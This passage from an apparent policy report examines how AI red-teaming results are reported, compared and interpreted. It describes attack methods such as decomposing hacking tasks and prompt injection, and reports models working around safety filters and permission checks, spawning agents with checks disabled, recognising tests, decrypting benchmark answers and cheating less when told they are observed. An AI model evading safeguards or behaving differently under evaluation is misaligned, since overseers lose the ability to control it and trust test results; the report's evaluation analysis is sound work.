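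Finally, the report must state what the testers left out. They may have worked only in English, skipped a risk because they lacked experts, or discarded a test that malfunctioned. These choices can be reasonable, but a developer could also drop the tests its model failed and report a misleadingly low failure rate, such as 2%, from the rest.

### How instructions change the result

Companies often leave the red-teaming instructions out of their reports. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (November 2026) examined how much this omission matters in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Three of them had worked on the 2024 survey or its sequel on computer security.

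The researchers first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They found thirteen dimensions on which the instructions and their setting differ: how narrowly the instructions name the risk, how long they are, whether they give examples, whether they define harm, who the testers are, what system the testers attack, what they may not do, what roles they have, how the results are scored, what form the findings take, how much time or how many queries the testers get, whether they work at the same time, and how they are rewarded. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits for human testers ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

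For the experiment, the team took real instructions from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each of the five for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of precision, producing 45 instruction sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most precise added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

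One attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers used the prompts against five models with downloadable weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After the team removed malfunctions, 20,812 results remained. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour.

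| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / at the middle level / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Instructions with examples succeeded 50% more often than those without. The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may trigger a refusal. Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones, and short ones did best once the analysis controlled for model and type of harm.

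The average success rate recovered at the most precise level only because of psychological harm. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell as the instructions became more precise. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those that named ricin succeeded 5.3% of the time, because the model was well guarded against such an obvious request. A developer could therefore lower its reported success rate without making the model any safer by telling testers to concentrate on well-known dangers.

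These effects are real but moderate. Switching from one kind of harm to another changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching the target model changed them by about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeeded to begin with, increases of that size would raise the success rate to roughly 20% and 21%. So the kind of harm testers were told to look for mattered almost as much as the model they attacked. But the four properties in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation between attacks.

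No people took part in the simulation, although the original instructions were written for people, who might ignore a poor instruction that a program follows exactly. The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the precision. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differ in other ways, so the thousands of attacks behind those two rows amount to a comparison of only five documents. The scores also depend on a single judging model. The main patterns held when the team repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target. This makes a quirk of the smaller models a less likely explanation, but the results still rest on only five source texts.

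Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what instructions the testers were given. This is a fair conclusion about low rates and about any comparison between two exercises. It goes too far for a successful attack, since a working recipe for ricin proves a flaw whatever the testers had been told.

### Why success rates often cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a January 2026 paper by six Microsoft researchers, argues that two rates can be compared only if both measure the same kind of thing and each measures it accurately.

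Counting rules alone can violate the first condition. Suppose that every harmful request has a 1% chance of success each time someone sends it. A team that sends each request once will report a rate of about 1%. A second team sends each request several times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*:

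| Attempts per request | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a real case. A paper introducing one jailbreak reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, and concluded that its own was more effective. But the new method was allowed 392 responses per request, from which another model picked the most promising, while the rival was allowed only one. The Microsoft team also tested repetition alone by sending harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

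Anthropic's 99% is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, and a company can suspend an account after the first few blocks. This is another reason to report how many tries the testers had.

Errors by the judge can distort a comparison between models even when the counting rules match. Suppose two models each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, and an automated judge classifies 80 of the 100 correctly in both cases. For the first model, the judge correctly flags 38 harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, for a total of 46 apparent attack successes. For the second, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a total of 60. The second model looks much less safe, though both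 gave the same number of harmful answers. Publishing only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so the Microsoft researchers recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each method of attack.

The test questions may also be poorly chosen. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers found that complying with only one of its ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine is not obviously unsafe. The researchers exempt red-teaming that aims only to discover flaws, because a team can show that a flaw exists without measuring how common it is.

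### Three system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Both contain much more about red-teaming than the 2023 reports that prompted the charge of security theatre. The table compares Anthropic's tests of Fable's safeguards against hacking with OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

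| What a reader needs | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attackers seeking help with ransomware, data theft and other hacking | Attackers who adapt over several turns; hidden instructions |
| Version and safeguards | Released version with safeguards | Jailbreaks without production safeguards; Gray Swan's tests with them |
| Testers and access | Three named firms; an in-house program that sees when a filter blocks it | Gray Swan; in-house attacking models |
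| Time and budget | About 74 hours for one firm; 400 calls for the in-house program | Results by number of attempts |
| Instructions | Not included | In outline |
| Scoring rule | Working exploits; company policy on permitted help | Whether an answer could meaningfully help with harm |
| Number of attempts | More than 6,500 requests by one firm and 6,700 by another | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, with rates for up to 15 attempts |
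| Before and after fixes | No paired rates | Reruns of earlier jailbreaks; comparisons with older models |
| What was left out | Two broken tasks removed, seven added | Some older tests retired as too easy |

The Anthropic card shows how much a red-teaming result can depend on the scoring rule. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent the 74 hours trying to make Fable reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It got no complete working attack from Fable alone, but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that in one of them Fable had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into harmless-looking pieces. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing steps.

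Anthropic argues that the weaker model did the critical work and expects that such models would do about as well unaided. A reader can't check this from the card, which describes no trial in which the same testers used only the weaker model. Its account of the tests also omits the testers' qualifications and the transcripts. Anthropic deserves credit for describing the sessions in enough detail for a reader to disagree. If it had reported only that nobody obtained a complete attack from Fable alone, readers wouldn't have known about the four working attacks. The passage on the other large test is less detailed. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and found no usable output, but the card doesn't state how many separate tasks those prompts covered or how long the work took.

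OpenAI's main difficulty is comparing Astra with older models. Its fixed set of jailbreaks came from programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that this is partly why those models do poorly on it. Some of Astra's improvement therefore comes from the test's design. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. This is good practice, but outsiders can't tell how different that attacker was without seeing its prompts. OpenAI also warns that scores in different system cards are generally not directly comparable, and it keeps a public log of changes to the card, including a correction to health scores after a faulty test set-up.

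Gray Swan tested both models, but with different kinds of attack. Its automated attacker extracted useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions, or 1%. Its prompt injections succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacks differed, Fable's lower rate does not show that it is safer than Astra. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is much sounder because both faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts.

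Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed on 22 September, shows why a report should state which safeguards were in force. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, the model refused malicious requests in agent tasks less often than any other model compared. Yet Anthropic judges the model's protections against hacking to be about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Both findings can be true, but quoting only one would give a misleading picture of the product.

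### Proposed reporting formats

A common format would make gaps like these easier to spot. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single record that combines a test's description, the details of each run and information about the model. The record flags missing settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each score, and identifies scores that are hard to compare because the set-ups differ. When the team applied the format to more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

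For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

The audit covers benchmarks, and the format would need additions for red-teaming. It relies on what developers have published and leaves decisions such as changes during a test to separate documents. This may be tolerable for a benchmark with fixed questions, but red-teamers change their approach as they go, so a reader needs to know what they tried and when they gave up.

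*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, proposes giving every fixed safety flaw a public identifier, like the CVE numbers that security specialists use for software flaws. Customers and regulators could then follow one flaw across several reports. However, the label "fixed" could mislead unless the entry also gave the failure rate before and after the repair.

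### What can stay secret

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. CSET mentions proprietary data and the danger of revealing how a company checks its software for weaknesses. The clearest case is a working jailbreak, which anyone could copy. Computer security researchers commonly publish a flaw once the company has repaired it, but this practice is harder to apply to an AI model whose flaw cannot be fully repaired.

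Most of the nine items give an attacker little help. A company can publish the testers' hours and qualifications, the model version, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates without revealing a single prompt. The exact instructions are more sensitive. If a company can't publish them, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along the thirteen dimensions instead. Their own data include replies with details of ricin production. They withhold the full collection of attacks and replies from the public but offer it on request to researchers and to the affected developers' safety teams.

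Gaps in testing are harder to report safely. A regulator needs to know that nobody tested a model in Arabic, for example, but an attacker could use the same information to choose where to begin. The company could give the regulator the full list of gaps immediately and publish it after filling them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers of this kind for models that developers use in their own research. The public would get summaries, some after a delay, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the details through secure channels. For red-teaming, the confidential tier could contain the working prompts, full transcripts, exact instructions, individual scores and discarded tests. Existing rules cover part of this. Europe's Code of Practice requires random samples of test outputs, and California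 makes companies keep unredacted copies. Anthropic already publishes a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), with a section on the scope of its redactions.

Tiered disclosure would settle most of the conflict over disclosing dangerous details, but the public still could not check the result, because people outside the confidential tier would have to trust those inside it. A regulator with capable testers could earn that trust by repeating a sample of the attacks and stating publicly whether the company's summary was accurate, without giving attackers useful information.

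Companies may also cite security to hide embarrassing results. Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure to regulators can hurt a developer's reputation, but argue that developers benefit when someone finds a problem early. A company about to launch a product may not agree, so a regulator with the full text should be able to overrule a redaction that protects only the company.

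## What a test can prove, and what it cannot

Even a fully documented test is much better at showing that a model is flawed than that it is safe. Testers prove a flaw when they get a dangerous answer they can reproduce, but if they get none, they know only that their own attempts failed. This result can still be good evidence of safety, and it is stronger the less likely an unsafe model would have been to pass the same test.

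Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test result should change the odds that a model has a dangerous ability. Testers can report a model failure by mistake, but if their checks would wrongly confirm a false finding only 5% of the time, a confirmed finding multiplies those odds by up to 20. When failures are rare, unsuccessful attempts to produce one barely lower the odds, because a model with the ability would probably have refused just as often.

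### Zero failures in 520 prompts

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of all the prompts that testers might send, and they send *n* of them, chosen independently. The model gets through one prompt without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want to know how high *p* could be before a clean result became implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5%:

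(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the testers would see a clean result less than 5% of the time.

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, and passing all of them would lower the limit to one in 701.

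A developer that has run the test can publish this limit without further testing, but few report even the numbers needed to calculate it. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result of this kind reported with the exact numbers of both failures and attempts.

### How far a clean result should shift an opinion

The upper limit does not tell a regulator how to choose between two possibilities, such as a risky model and an acceptable one. For that, the regulator can divide the chance of a clean result from the risky model by the chance of a clean result from the acceptable one. If their failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₀, this likelihood ratio is

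[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the acceptable model.

Suppose a company says it has halved a model's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a regulator thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. A test of 520 prompts then finds no failures. This would happen 77% of the time if the claim were true and 59% of the time if the rate were still 1 in 1,000, so the regulator should lower the probability that the claim is false from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to 7%.

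| Failure rates, risky / acceptable | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance the model is risky after no failures | After exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 / 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 / 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 / 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 66% |

*All rows assume 520 independent prompts and a 50% chance beforehand that the model is risky.*

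In the top row, a single failure makes the model seem safer. At those rates, a risky model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. Kaur calculates that in a test of this size, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the risky model fails more often than about once in 750 prompts, and weaker evidence if it fails less often. Null results can therefore be useful evidence. Any failure still proves that the model *can* fail, but the table is about how often it does.

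### What counts with skilled attackers

Good red-teamers adapt their attacks and may spend days on one goal, so the failure rate on random prompts poorly describes what they can do. Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. The formula stays the same, but *n* now counts campaigns.

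If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, its failure to break a model has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A regulator who thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should then lower that estimate to 10%. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 benchmark prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence as this one unsuccessful campaign. If a second independent team of the same quality also fails to break the model, the regulator's estimate should fall to about 1%.

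Another team might break unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 85% of the time, perhaps because its scoring rule is so loose that vague, harmless answers count as successes. Its attack success rate looks just as impressive, but when it fails, the ratio is 0.10/0.15, and the regulator's estimate that the model is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Five failed campaigns in a row would be slightly weaker evidence than a single failed campaign by the more discriminating team. A success would barely change the estimate either, raising it only from 50% to 51%.

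A mandate that requires the attack success rate therefore leaves out half of what a regulator needs. To supply the rest, testers have to run the same procedure against a model known to have the dangerous ability, called a positive control. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how the procedure did against them. Measuring how often the procedure succeeds against a safe model is harder, because somebody first has to establish that the model is safe. Even a rough upper limit on that rate would help, and it would err on the cautious side. The 90%, 85% and 10% in these examples are illustrations. Kaur reviewed public documents and found no such pair of rates for a real red team. Until developers publish them, outsiders can only guess which of the two teams did the testing.

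### When the trials are not independent

The formulas assume independent trials, but trials in real tests are seldom independent. Test designers often write a few dozen templates and reword each one many times. If AdvBench consisted of 52 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always treated the ten wordings alike, a clean result would count as 52 trials instead of 520, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%.

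In practice, different wordings of the same request are only partly alike. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family of prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of just 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 and the limit roughly doubles. The correction is approximate, but resemblance between prompts certainly makes a clean result easier to get and less informative.

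Trials are easiest to miscount when the attackers are skilled. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each responding to the model's last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start by someone who doesn't know what the first attacker tried. The firm 10a Labs sent 6,700 prompts to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 without obtaining usable output. If those prompts were independent, the result would put an upper limit of about 1 in 2,200 on the failure rate. That calculation would be invalid if the prompts came from a handful of long campaigns, and the value of the result would then depend on how well those campaigns would have worked against an unsafe model.

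Even a small, careful test can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led its Claude 2 model to give an answer worse than a standard refusal, which puts the failure rate per prompt somewhere between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot use the model card to calculate the failure rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual answers.

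The prompts must also resemble what the model will meet in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 queries from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. A difference is expected, because the real queries were mostly ordinary requests rather than attacks. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, but no large public collection of them seems to exist. Without that comparison, a clean result on the benchmark doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate under attack. Attackers also look for prompts that work and share them, rather than choosing prompts at random.

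### Null results and rare catastrophes

A law that accepted null results as evidence of safety would work reasonably well for common failures. China's 90% pass mark has weaknesses, but each test has at least 1,000 questions, which is a large enough sample. If the questions were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 15% would almost never pass.

Testing for rare catastrophic failures takes many prompts. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. It should then approve a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Suppose also that the regulator starts from even odds, and that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 attempts, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure before approving a model. It would need 9,204 if the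 unsafe model fails once in 1,000 attempts, 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000 and 921,028 if it fails once in 100,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of passing a 520-prompt test, so a rule that treated a pass as proof of safety would approve nearly every model in that comparison, safe or unsafe.

Failures this rare do occur. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters and broken permission checks, and occasionally launching further agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If Anthropic had instead examined a random sample of 520 outputs, it would have had at least a 94% chance of finding none of these cases.

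A program can send a million prompts overnight, but somebody has to write enough different prompts and judge the answers. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a million prompts should produce about one real failure, and an automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would leave it among about 10,000 false alarms. Kaur sets the practical ceiling at 100,000 independent trials. If a risky model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 attempts, a clean result from that many trials cannot halve the odds that the model is risky. The ceiling is a judgment, and better attack programs may raise it or find rare failures far more efficiently than random prompts do. Kaur calls that possibility the most important open question about the argument, and does not claim that help with biological weapons or any other particular danger is that rare.

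The difference between what a failure and a clean result can prove is more useful to lawmakers than any single threshold. A law can require a developer to repair the model after a confirmed failure or explain why it won't, but it should not let a clean result end the inquiry into a rare danger. Kaur suggests that developers should say openly when clean tests cannot settle the matter and name the other evidence they rely on. This could include monitoring in use, limits on access and trials with human subjects, though each has weaknesses.

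### The tested model and the released one

All these calculations apply to the model that was tested, and the public may get a different one. Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, at several points during training. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports on the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Outside evaluators, however, receive different versions, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some without that training.

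Testing can also predate a model's release by weeks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, published its assessment of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research on 9 November, the day the model was released. Its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR discloses this, so readers of the assessment can allow for it, but a headline saying only that METR tested Mythos 5.2 would leave it out.

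Testing a version other than the one released is sometimes the better choice. If a model with no safeguards cannot help to make a weapon, the same model with safeguards presumably can't either. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a test under conditions that make harm more likely can set an upper limit on harm in ordinary use. The reasoning fails if the developer trains the model further or connects it to new tools after the test. A good result with safeguards also sets no limit for the model without them, so Fable's good result is no guide to Mythos. A mandate could require a developer to repeat key tests on the version it releases, or to explain why the earlier results still hold. This would also matter for updates, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

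### When a model recognises the test

Even the right version may behave differently in a test than in use, and many models can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each did better than the same company's other models. Because the study asked models directly, its results don't show how often they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour when they identify a likely test.

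Some models do act on the recognition that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that come closer to showing cause and effect. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning.

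A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that some models respond much more than others to being told they are in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) reported placing two models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and compared the models in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. A model that is told it is in a benchmark may also react differently from one that only suspects it.

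Other results are less clear about whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, an open-weight model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others, but the researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

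If evaluators count only the cases where a model says it suspects a test, they will miss many others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such statements extremely rare in its own tests and treats their frequency as a lower bound on how often models are suspicious. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also look for suspicion it doesn't state. In work that Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise, Anthropic found internal signs that a model thought it was being tested in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

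*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's latest internal audit, investigators judged that Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both. The audit overstated the model's safety if suspicion made it more careful, and understated it if the model took risks because it thought nothing was real.

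Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference by subtracting the rate of a behaviour in ordinary use from its rate in tests. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If other evidence shows that scheming is 20 percentage points more common in use, the rate in use is 25%, and the model should have failed. An average across tests and use cannot reveal this gap, because a model that never misbehaves in tests and always does in use has the same average, over equal numbers of both, as one that misbehaves half the time in each. More runs of the same test won't reveal it either. Testers have to compare the two settings, and some invented scenarios have no real-world equivalent to compare with.

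A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters less when testing for misuse than when testing the model's own conduct. A red-teamer's request for a pathogen looks much like a criminal's, so a model that refuses one has little reason to help the other. A test of whether an agent will deceive its employer depends far more on whether the agent believes the employer is real. An observed failure still counts, since a model that deceives testers in a staged office is clearly capable of deception, but a clean result becomes doubtful. This also weakens Kaur's calculation, because a positive control that doesn't recognise the test will make the procedure look better at telling safe models from unsafe ones than it is when a model does recognise it.

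### From test scores to real harm

Finally, even when a model behaves in a test exactly as it would in use, it can cause much less harm than its score suggests, or more. In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough to suggest that it had reached one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and models had begun to reach the top of the test's scale, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. A score at the top of a test's scale can also understate the danger. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results.

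Biology offers the best evidence on how far test scores and harm can diverge. Language models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and many people infer that they could teach a beginner to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that inference in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

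Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. At growing cells, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Assembling DNA went badly, partly because the models often supplied wrong sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

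The trial shows that these models' high scores on written biology tests did not translate into a large advantage for these novices. Its main result was null, but that does not show that the models gave no help, because the test was weak. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative because it makes an average effect much above 2.6 unlikely, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

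The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models, and they expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve. Two in five participants with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. The trial also did not cover experts, or the effort of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make the real task harder. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The 2025 result can neither confirm nor refute that judgment, because Mythos 5.1 is a much stronger model. The judgment rests on the company's assessment, without a published trial of comparable size to support it.

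A government that wanted a current answer would have to run the experiment again, with more participants or with tasks that more of them could finish. It would also have to publish the results faster than Hong and colleagues, whose paper came out six months after their last session. By then, developers had already replaced the models in the study.

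## Who tests, who pays and who may look

A clean result is better evidence of safety when the testers were more likely to break an unsafe model, but outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for how likely that was. Testers differ in their skill, their access and what they stand to lose by reporting bad news. They may be the developer's own staff, contractors it chooses and pays, evaluators someone else chooses or licenses, or members of the public.

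### Four kinds of tester

A developer's own red team has the most access. Its members can work on early snapshots for months, switch safeguards off, and ask the engineer who built a filter how it works. The company can start fixing the flaws they find the same day. But team members can usually publish only what the company approves. An employee who finds a serious flaw a week before launch has to tell managers who want to go ahead, and may risk a promotion or their job by doing so.

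A contract may give the tester little more than access to the model and a deadline. When Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided which of the possible breaks counted and published the outcome in its own system card. Contractors also have a reason to write gentle reports without being asked, because only a few companies buy this kind of work and the contractors hope to keep them as customers.

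An evaluator that charges no fee can still depend on the developer. METR needs developers' permission to see unreleased models and confidential information. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR was right to disclose this condition, but readers cannot tell whether the approval process changed the report.

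Evaluators appointed by someone other than the developer are rarer, and government institutes come closest. A developer can't cut the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, though it could end the voluntary access on which the institute relies. Since August 2026 the European Commission's testers have had a legal right to access, so they need not fear losing it over an unwelcome finding. A private verifier with a government licence would be less secure, because it could lose its licence if it missed a danger, and the developer might stop hiring it if it found one.

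Members of the public who test a model see only the released product, with its safeguards on, and often can't tell which version of the model answered them. They can publish what they like and have no contract to protect, but a developer can close their accounts, and some fear a lawsuit. They also outnumber any red team and keep testing after launch.

### What deeper access adds

Suppose two equally skilled teams test the same model for help with biological weapons. One has three days with a chat window. The other has four weeks, a version of the model without safeguards, the company's internal test results and two engineers to answer questions.

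If the first team gets only refusals, it can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or sits behind a separate filter. Each explanation calls for a different attack, so the team has to guess which to try next. The second team can put the same question to the model without its safeguards. If that model answers well, the team knows that only the safeguards prevented an answer, and it can ask what the filter detects and write a request that it would miss.

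Testers can learn things from internal documents that they cannot learn by prompting the model. The documents may show that the company ran a test, disliked the result and dropped it, or that it trained the model on questions much like those in the test. Staff can also tell testers that an alarm exists but nobody checks it at weekends. With only chat access, a tester would have to trigger the alarm at a weekend and notice that nobody responded.

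Deep access also has drawbacks. An evaluator who can copy a model's weights, or a list of its known weaknesses, is a security risk. Evaluators who spend weeks working with helpful engineers may adopt the engineers' view of what matters, and developers that share secrets tend to ask for a say over the report. These drawbacks don't justify limiting evaluators to chatting with the model, but they make the terms of access as important as the amount, and outsiders rarely see those terms.

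### How far outside checks go today

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant deeper access, it is usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers of such an assessment may be unable to tell whether the developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

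The paper, which has 48 listed authors, proposes a more demanding kind of audit. Auditors would verify the developer's claims about safety and security and also evaluate its systems and practices, using confidential information. To show how much confidence a particular audit deserves, the paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
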